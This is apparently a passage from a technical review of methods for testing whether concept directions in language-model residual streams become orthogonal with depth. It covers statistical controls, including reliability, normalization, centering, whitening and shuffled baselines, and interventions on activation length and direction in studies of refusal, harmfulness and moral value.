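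A high split-half cosine does not rule out errors common to both halves. Two language models wrote the stories, and the median cosine between vectors from the two writers' stories was only about 0.87. Random halves contain stories from both writers, so comparing them does not reveal this difference. The split-half test also used only one layer in each model, so it cannot show whether reliability changes with depth.

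Varshney measured the reliability of directions at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. The split-half cosine was 0.979 to 0.981 at layers 4, 8 and 12, and 0.993 to 0.994 at layers 16, 20 and 24. Noise could explain a cosine that falls with depth only if later directions were less reliable, but they were slightly more reliable. If a second concept's direction were equally reliable, a true cosine of 0.5 would be measured as 0.495 at layer 12 and 0.498 at layer 16.

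These measurements make noise an unlikely explanation for the fall that Chua and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. In Varshney's data, the distance between the two classes averaged 0.84 to 1.57 standard deviations per dimension. If Chua and colleagues used 300 replies in each set, a distance of only 0.17 standard deviations per dimension would give a reliability of 0.81, and a distance of 0.10 would give 0.60. However, Varshney studied a different model and different texts, and refusals may differ less from harmful replies than harmful prompts do from harmless ones. A split-half test on Chua and colleagues' replies would show whether noise explains the fall.

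The split-half test should cover every layer in the comparison, because reliability may differ between, say, layers 12 and 27. Varshney faced a similar problem with quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision. The refusal direction in a 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.965 with the direction in the original model. Quantization could have made the direction noisier without turning it, and a reliability estimate from the original model would have missed that added noise. Varshney therefore ran a split-half test within the 4-bit copy. The result was 0.980, so noise did not account for the whole difference.

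Other work on concept vectors also counts irrelevant features of the texts as noise. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to keep only the features that best distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it. It then recomputes the difference of means at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering success rose from 38% to 46% for coordination with other AI systems and from 16% to 26% for sycophancy, but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. These are the best results from four settings, with 50 prompts per concept, so a single prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points.

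When Zhao and colleagues added the discarded features back in increasing amounts, steering generally became less effective. Noise can therefore make directions less effective for steering as well as lower their cosine similarity, but the experiment does not measure how noise changes with depth.

### Scaling activations before averaging

Scaling every activation to length 1 before averaging removes most of the effect of unequal activation lengths. Longer activations have more influence on the direction of the average, and scaling the finished concept direction to length 1 does not correct this.

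However, scaling the activations to unit length can create similarity between unrelated concepts. Suppose neutral texts have the activation (10, 0, 0), texts with one concept have (10, 10, 0), and texts with another have (10, 0, 10). The raw concept directions are (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), with a cosine of zero. After scaling, the activations are (1, 0, 0), (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), so the concept directions become (−0.29, 0.71, 0) and (−0.29, 0, 0.71). Their cosine is 0.15.

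The similarity appears because adding a new component to a vector of fixed length shrinks the old one. The effect is negligible if the concept components are only a tenth as long as the rest of the activation, but it grows with their relative size. If concepts take up more of the stream in later layers, scaling could partly hide a fall in their cosine. Reporting the results with and without scaling makes a hidden fall easier to spot.

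Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a normalization check in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, but it is weaker evidence than it can appear. They recorded activations from Llama, Qwen and Mistral models while each played 30 characters in conversations. A classifier then identified the character by finding the activations with the highest cosine similarity. Its AUC (on the same scale as AUROC) was 0.77 for Llama, 0.56 for Qwen and 0.57 for Mistral.

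Scaling every activation to length 1 before computing the cosines changed these results by less than 0.005. Sun and colleagues correctly describe this as a check on their software, since cosine similarity already divides by length.

Scaling the finished concept directions at every layer cannot rule out the ways norm growth might affect them. Separate additions, unequal lengths and noisy averages all change a direction before anyone computes its cosine with another one. If the cosine still falls after scaling, the study has excluded only uniform stretching, which could not have caused the fall.

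Sun and colleagues also compared activations rather than concept directions, so their check involved no averaging. A linear classifier identified the characters from the same activations much better than cosine similarity did, with an AUC of 0.97 for Llama, 0.73 for Qwen and 0.80 for Mistral. Restricting cosine similarity to ten directions from that classifier raised its AUC by 0.11 to 0.14, while restricting it to the ten directions with the most variance lowered it slightly. The unrestricted cosine missed a lot of the available information because it included many dimensions that had little to do with the characters.

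### Subtracting a common mean

Activations in a layer often share a large average component, which raises the cosine similarity between them. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured this effect in layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They clustered the activations and averaged each cluster. The mean cosine between cluster averages was 0.362, and it fell to 0.002 when they centered the activations by subtracting their overall mean. In an image model, centering lowered the mean cosine from 0.298 to −0.001.

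A cosine profile of raw concept averages could therefore fall just because the common component weakens with depth. Subtracting the mean activation at every layer reveals this effect, but it does not change a difference of means.

Centering the concept vectors themselves is riskier because it largely determines their average cosine. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, gives a short proof. After centering, the K vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. If every vector has length r and the mean cosine between different vectors is c, then

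K r² + K(K − 1) r² c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

Centering a set of concept directions, by subtracting their mean from each one, makes their average cosine −1 for two directions, about −0.2 for six and about −0.001 for 1,036. Two directions of equal length would become exact opposites, whatever they represent. The average cosine of 0.26 that Reblitz-Richardson found among six moral directions would fall to about −0.2. If a researcher centered the directions at every layer, their average cosine could stay flat even while the original directions separated.

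By the same arithmetic, a large set of vectors with similar lengths would have a mean cosine close to zero after centering even if they formed a few tight groups on opposite sides of the origin. Brzozowski and Chung interpret their value of 0.002 as a sign that the cluster averages are spread evenly around the origin, but such groups could also produce it. The identity holds only approximately here because they subtracted the mean of the activations rather than the mean of the cluster averages. The drop from 0.362 is still good evidence of a large common component.

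Abrahao withdrew some earlier results of the same kind because of this identity, and recommends looking at how widely individual cosines vary. Researchers studying orthogonalisation after centering would similarly need to follow particular pairs of concepts, such as harmfulness and refusal, instead of the average over all pairs.

### Whitening at each layer

Whitening transforms the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. This removes the effect of layers that stretch some directions more than others.

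Brzozowski and Chung criticize the simpler method of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of axes in the residual stream. Full whitening avoids this problem but requires a good estimate of how all the coordinates vary together. With too few texts, researchers have to add a constant to the variances, and a fixed constant can itself produce a trend, as may have happened in Zhu and colleagues' depth profiles.

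Whitening also gives directions with little variance as much weight as those with a lot. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) calculated the size of this effect in image models. In one of them, CLIP, 95 of the 768 dimensions carry roughly two thirds of the squared length of the centered vectors before whitening and 12% (95/768) after. If the low-variance directions contain mostly noise, whitening makes the noise more prominent.

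The reliability formula shows how many texts whitening may require. Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1 within each class, so the total variance equals the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 300 texts per class, the noise term is 4,096 × 2/300, or about 27. The squared distance between the whitened class averages must therefore be at least about 27 for the reliability to reach 0.5.

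A broader criticism is that whitening makes almost all vectors nearly perpendicular to each other. It began as a response to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which whitened the word vectors at the model's output and studied more than 900 concepts arranged in hierarchies. The paper found that the vector for a broad category, such as "animal", is perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower category, such as "mammal".

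*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that a broad category's vector would be perpendicular to the difference between it and a narrower category's vector even if the categories were meaningless. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly perpendicular. Suppose the words a, b and c then have perpendicular vectors of length 1, a made-up broad category has the average vector p = (a + b + c)/3, and a narrower category contains only a. Then p · a and p · p are both 1/3, so p · (a − p) is zero, whatever the words mean.

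Real models have more words than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular. The critics ran the original code on nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and on the random word vectors of an untrained model, and found similar patterns in both cases. In their plots, joy and sadness looked perpendicular, although the critics expected opposite emotions to have a negative cosine.

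Park, the first author of the criticized paper, replied that the plot of joy and sadness lacked an estimated vector for joy. With that vector, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22. Random directions in a space of 2,048 or more dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or less, so whitening had not made these two concepts perpendicular.

Park agreed that the original experiments needed better baselines and described three new ones. Replacing each broad category with a random one gave nonzero cosines, so high dimensionality alone did not explain the result. Shuffling the word vectors produced perpendicular directions as long as the broad category contained all the words in the narrow one, as the critics' argument predicts. But when Park and colleagues estimated the two categories from separate words, only the real vectors still gave perpendicular directions.

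The reply defends the hierarchical result well, which depends on a specific relation between categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also finds robust hierarchical structure in language models. It attributes the structure to which words tend to occur near each other, and concludes that explaining it does not require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

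The criticism still applies to a low whitened cosine between two ordinary concepts. If nonsense concepts have equally low cosines, a low value is not evidence that the model has separated the real ones. A depth profile would need to include nonsense concepts at every layer, estimated from the same number of texts as the real concepts and whitened in the same way.

### Shuffled labels and other baselines

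Researchers can estimate the chance level of cosine similarity at a layer by randomly reassigning the labels "with the concept" and "without the concept" and recomputing the direction. Repeating this many times shows how similar two directions can be when the labels are random. Unlike the theoretical value of 1/√d, this estimate reflects the uneven variance of real activations.

This matters most when a few directions account for most of the variance. At layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, a single direction held 92% of the variance across Lee's prompts. Random differences between groups of those prompts would lie mostly along that direction, so two shuffled directions would usually be nearly parallel or nearly opposite. If the dominant direction became weaker in later layers, the typical size of the shuffled cosines would fall. A similar fall in the cosine between two real but noisy concept directions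 would then be weak evidence about the concepts.

The comparison should use the full distribution of shuffled cosines, because positive and negative values can average to zero even when most are large in magnitude. It should also copy the design of the original study. If two concepts share a baseline set as large as each concept's own set of texts, their shuffled directions should share one too, and the average cosine between those directions will be about 0.5. If each text has a matched opposite, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. Otherwise the shuffled directions will contain variation between pairs that cancels in the real ones.

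Directions from shuffled labels contain no concept signal, so they cannot be used to measure how reliable the real directions are. They can also be too weak a baseline. Abrahao examined earlier claims that meaningful groups of words are hundreds of times better separated than shuffled groups. Random points with the same variances and correlations as the word averages, but no connection to language, came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of the same separation. Most of the apparent advantage over shuffled groups therefore required no structure beyond those variances and correlations, although the test is strict because the real categories help create the variances.

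Cosines between other concepts are a stricter baseline than cosines between random directions. In *From Stories to Features*, the 1,036 concept vectors at layer 25 of Qwen3-8B varied over the equivalent of only 10.3 directions. This implies a typical cosine of about 1/√10.3, or 0.31, between two concepts in the set, compared with 0.016 for random directions in the full space. The largest common direction accounts for 24% of the variation and separates broadly positive concepts, such as earning trust, from negative ones, such as exploitation. A cosine of 0.3 between two value-laden concepts could therefore reflect little more than a shared positive or negative tone.

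If the cosine between harmfulness and refusal fell with depth while the typical cosine in a large reference set stayed the same, the fall would be specific to that pair. If both fell, a change affecting the whole layer would be a more likely explanation. Reblitz-Richardson's non-moral concepts served a similar purpose at a single layer.

### Matching the controls to the explanations

The controls work best together, because a fall can have several causes and each control addresses only some of them.

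| Possible explanation for the fall | Control | Expected result if the explanation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Noise grows relative to the concept signals | Split-half test at every layer | Cosine stays flat after correction for reliability |
| Error from a shared set of texts changes with depth | Separate baseline texts, or cosines between different halves | Fall shrinks or disappears |
| Differences in activation length disappear in later layers | Scaling each activation to length 1 before averaging | Early cosine drops and the profile becomes flatter |
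| Raw concept averages lose a common component | Subtracting the mean activation, or using differences of means | Early cosine drops and the profile becomes flatter |
| Layers stretch some directions more than others | Whitening at every layer, with nonsense concepts for comparison | Whitened cosine stays flat |
| A few directions account for less of the variance | Shuffled labels at every layer | Shuffled cosines become smaller at the same layers |
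| Layers add different components to each concept | Raw dot products, followed by interventions on the model | Fall remains after all the other controls |

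## Interventions on direction, length and concept

Even when statistical controls show that two concept directions really differ at a layer, the difference may not affect the model's output, because later layers may not use it. Researchers test for an effect by changing an activation while the model is running and observing how the output changes. Some of these interventions change only the length of the residual-stream vector or only its direction, while others add, remove or reverse a single concept.

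### Equal-sized changes in length and direction

It is hard to compare changes in length and direction fairly, because stretching a vector by 10% and turning it by 10 degrees move it by different distances. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, solved this by fixing the distance, δ. To change the length of an activation x, they multiplied it by 1 + δ/‖x‖ or 1 − δ/‖x‖. To change its direction, they turned it toward a random perpendicular direction by the angle

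θ = arccos(1 − δ² / (2‖x‖²))

If x has length 20 and δ is 5, the length becomes 25 or 15, or the vector turns by about 14 degrees.

They made these changes to every token at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, where the stream's length is typically 15 to 25. They measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which was 4.107 without any change. They also tested whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 200 pairs that tested subject–verb agreement.

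| Distance moved (δ) | Added loss, length changed | Added loss, direction changed | Agreement accuracy, length changed | Agreement accuracy, direction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5% | 67.4% |

At the smallest distance, changing the direction raised the loss about 40 times as much as changing the length. The gap narrowed at larger distances partly because the increase in loss from changing the direction leveled off. At δ = 10, changing the direction gave a loss of about 11.2, already worse than assigning equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

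Agreement accuracy showed the opposite pattern, and Vardhan and Teja conclude that length carries information about a word's place in the sentence's grammatical tree. The correlation between length and depth in the tree was 0.142 in the unchanged model and 0.036 after the length changes. However, even the original correlation accounts for only 2% of the variation in length. Length also predicted a word's part of speech poorly. A classifier reached 29.7% accuracy from length, 81.6% from direction and 82.3% from the full activation, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

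The length of the residual-stream vector can affect the output even if no layer uses it directly. The same update rotates a longer vector less, so changing the length at one layer changes the direction at the next.

One of Vardhan and Teja's own tests supports this explanation. They replaced the outputs of the normalization layers with outputs from an undisturbed run, which undid 29.9% of the loss caused by the length changes. Apart from the tiny effect of ε, the length changes can alter a normalization layer's output only by changing the stream's direction, so at least this part of the damage came through direction.

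The results on loss were similar in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B but reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where length changes did about five times as much damage at δ = 2. Vardhan and Teja suspect that TinyLlama's RMSNorm is responsible, but RMSNorm removes length just as LayerNorm does. The fixed distance could also explain the reversal, because residual streams in some Llama models are many times shorter than in Pythia. A length change of 2 either doubles or erases a vector of length 2.

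### Length and the strength of a concept

The random changes of direction in that experiment were unrelated to any concept. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests of truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, discarding the norm barely affected the classifiers, and classifiers that used the norm alone averaged only 52% accuracy.

Aparin and Gaintseva also controlled direction and length separately while their seven models generated text. At three quarters of each model's depth, they replaced every activation x with

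y = β ‖x‖ (γ s + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here, s and v are unit vectors: s is the concept direction, and v is the direction of the rest of the activation. The number γ sets the cosine between the new activation and the concept direction, and β sets the new length relative to the old one. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering, and the percentage-point improvement on the concept's test, such as the share of positive continuations.

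| Cosine with the concept (γ) | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Concept test, β = 0.9 | Concept test, β = 1 | Concept test, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.5 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.2 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 84 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

Changing the length had little effect on the concept tests, but under strong steering a longer activation did much less damage to the model's general language ability. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector can hold more information besides the steered concept. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, because the next layer receives the same input at every value of β. However, a longer stream weakens the effect of later layers' updates, which may be harmful when the input to those layers is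 badly distorted.

Changing the activation's direction also raised perplexity when its cosine with the concept direction stayed the same. Aparin and Gaintseva kept that cosine and the activation's length fixed and turned the rest of the activation by about 11 degrees, which raised perplexity by 22% to 23%.

These results suggest that length carries little information about the concepts tested. But they only cover length changes of up to 20% at a single layer, whereas in many models the length of the residual stream grows severalfold across layers.

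### Harmfulness and refusal

Steering can also test whether two directions with a low cosine have different effects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last token of the chat template. Directions of these kinds become less similar in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama 2, their average cosine was about 0.1, roughly six times the random floor.

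Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. This test alone gives little reason to think the two directions represent different concepts.

To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognizing harm required an answer that did not sound like a refusal. In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

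However, the tests also differed in where the directions were added. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. The refusal direction may simply make "No" more likely when the model is about to answer. The directions would still differ in function, one being used to judge the request and the other to prepare the reply, but the experiment does not show how much of this difference depends on position.

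The same study shows that directions that overlap substantially can differ in their effects. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm. For requests in that category, subtracting its own direction at the best layer changed the answer to "No" in every case. Subtracting the direction for adult content was equally effective, but subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed the answer in only 32% of cases.

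### Moral, grammatical and economic value

Overlap between concepts can also distort a model's judgments. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) described 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set of sentences kept the grammar correct and varied the price of an irrelevant background object.

Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 in Gemma-2 9B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children and 9.29 to another about paying for clean water projects. Its ratings of economic value had a correlation of 0.73 with morality but only 0.2 to 0.3 with the object's actual price. Morality influenced the grammar and economic ratings,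 but grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings.

Cho and colleagues found a similar overlap in the residual stream. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each kind of value, then took the dot product of every sentence's activation with each vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the moral and grammatical dot products peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. The correlation between the moral and economic dot products was 0.37 in layer 9 and −0.80 in layer 17.

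This correlation depends on both the directions and how the activations vary, so it can differ from the directions' cosine similarity. For example, if activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, their dot products with the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a correlation of 0.8. Dot products with two orthogonal concept directions can therefore rise and fall together across real texts.

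To test whether this overlap affected the ratings, the researchers ablated the morality vector at one layer at a time. Ordinary ablation subtracts an activation's component along a vector v of length 1. Cho and colleagues found that this did not reliably change even the moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

x − 2(x · v) v

If x is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), ordinary ablation gives (0, 4) and shortens the activation from 5 to 4. Subtracting twice the component along v instead gives (−3, 4), which reverses the concept but keeps the stream's length at 5 at that layer, so shortening cannot explain the effects of this intervention.

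In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, doubled ablation of the morality vector lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. It also brought the model's grammar ratings closer to human ratings and, at the best layer, raised the correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently. The pattern was similar in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B.

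The moral component therefore interferes with other judgments, and a model that represented these kinds of value more separately might judge them better. If a grammar rating were the sum of a grammatical part and 0.4 times a moral part, removing the moral part would fix the rating, but reversing it would make immoral sentences seem more grammatical. The improvement from reversing the moral component suggests that the vector contained only some of the moral information behind the ratings, or that later layers restored some of it. The gain also varied across layers, so the result at the best layer is larger than the typical effect.

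### Concept directions that turn together

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 small and found that their concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next. To test whether the directions turned together, Oskin fitted a single rotation between neighboring layers to about 250,000 activations, without using the concept directions. The rotation predicted the next layer's concept directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming the directions did not turn.

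Because the directions mostly turn together, most of this turning cannot cause orthogonalisation. If R² is the share of each direction's squared length that the rotation predicts, and the rest is unrelated between concepts, the cosine shrinks by roughly 7% per layer, so a cosine of 0.6 at layer 1 would fall to about 0.42 by layer 6. It would fall to 0.16 if each direction turned independently by 29 degrees per layer.

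The residual-stream norm grew by a factor of 1.59 over the same layers. If the concept directions grew by the same factor, entirely through unrelated additions, a cosine of 0.6 between two of them would fall to 0.24. The shared rotation suggests a smaller fall, though Oskin measured how the directions moved as a set, not the cosine between each pair.

Oskin's interventions focused on the angle between the activations and the output direction, which raises the scores of the tokens the model is about to predict. Attention normally writes its updates nearly perpendicular to this direction. A 10-degree rotation toward it, applied to the vectors that attention averages across tokens, raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. Without the averaging, the two rotations did almost equal damage. Oskin concludes that this near-perpendicular angle protects the developing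 prediction from being blurred with the predictions for other tokens.

Training can change this geometry substantially and leave ordinary test scores nearly the same. Oskin added a penalty that pushed every layer toward the output direction. Only 6 of 15 training runs produced usable models, but those had an average perplexity of 19.5, compared with 19.2 for the usable models trained normally. In the first half of the network, activations effectively varied over 14 dimensions instead of about 24. The attention and MLP blocks also made very large contributions to the answer that almost canceled out.

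In another experiment, a penalty held the first six layers perpendicular to the output direction and the last six parallel to it. Only two of eight runs finished. Both reached the target angles, but one had norms close to a normal model's after the first layer, while the other's rose to 114 times the normal level in layers 1 to 3. The two models had perplexities of 20.6 and 33.0. Models with similar angles to the output direction can therefore have very different norms.

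Inserting a fixed rotation halfway through the network made training more reliable, and seven of eight runs were usable. Oskin could then choose random axes in advance and train the early layers to organize their activations along them. Perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. The direction a model uses for a concept is therefore largely arbitrary, so the cosine between two concept directions is more meaningful than either direction alone.

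### When orthogonal directions have the same effect

Two directions can have similar effects even when their cosine similarity is low. One search in the 2,048-dimensional chat model Qwen1.5-1.8B started with a steering vector that made the model answer in Python code. The next step was to look for new vectors that had a similar effect on the activations eight layers later but were perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of these vectors also made the model write code.

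The 800 perpendicular vectors may all have contained a small part of a single code direction. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.58 with (1, 1, 1). If 800 perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine with one direction, that cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At that maximum, a vector of length 20 would have a component of about 0.7 along the shared direction.

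The new vectors needed to be much longer than the original, about 20 compared with 7, and lost their effect when scaled down to length 7. Sums of several new vectors, rescaled to the length of one, still produced code, as expected if the vectors share a common component. But the vectors may also have worked by pushing the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text.

Adding an unrelated vector to a concept direction can also turn it with little change in its effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. The steering effect changed by an average of 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations in a Llama and a Qwen model. If the original vectors also had length 1, each one turned by 45 degrees. Separate additions of this kind to two concept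 directions would halve the cosine between them but leave their steering effects almost the same. Norm growth could orthogonalise concept directions in this way with almost no functional change.

Orthogonal directions with different effects can still interact in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing one direction can change how strongly the model expresses another orthogonal to it. The paper proposes a stricter test of independence, in which removing one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other.

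*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful steering experiment shows a way to control the model, but not that the model uses the steering vector as a variable in its computation. The paper also cites an experiment in which encouraging features to be orthogonal reduced interference between them. Orthogonality can therefore help keep concepts separate, though it doesn't guarantee that they are.

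### Intervening on norm growth itself

None of these tests varies norm growth while measuring the cosine similarity between concept directions. One way to do this is to compare architectures that alter norm growth, but intervening on a trained model would avoid comparing models with different training.

Shortening the residual stream would not be enough to change a model's predictions or the cosines between concepts. Both would stay the same if someone halved the stream after layer 10 of a pre-norm model and also halved every later update. Repeating this at other layers could make the average norm flat across layers without affecting either.

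A more informative test would halve the stream after layer 10 but leave the later updates at full strength. The stream would probably be shorter at every later layer, but the later updates would make up a larger share of it. If orthogonalisation comes from separate additions that dilute what two concepts have in common, their cosine should fall faster than in the unmodified model, despite the shorter stream. Later layers would also receive unusual inputs, which might change their updates, so researchers would need to measure the updates as well as the cosines.
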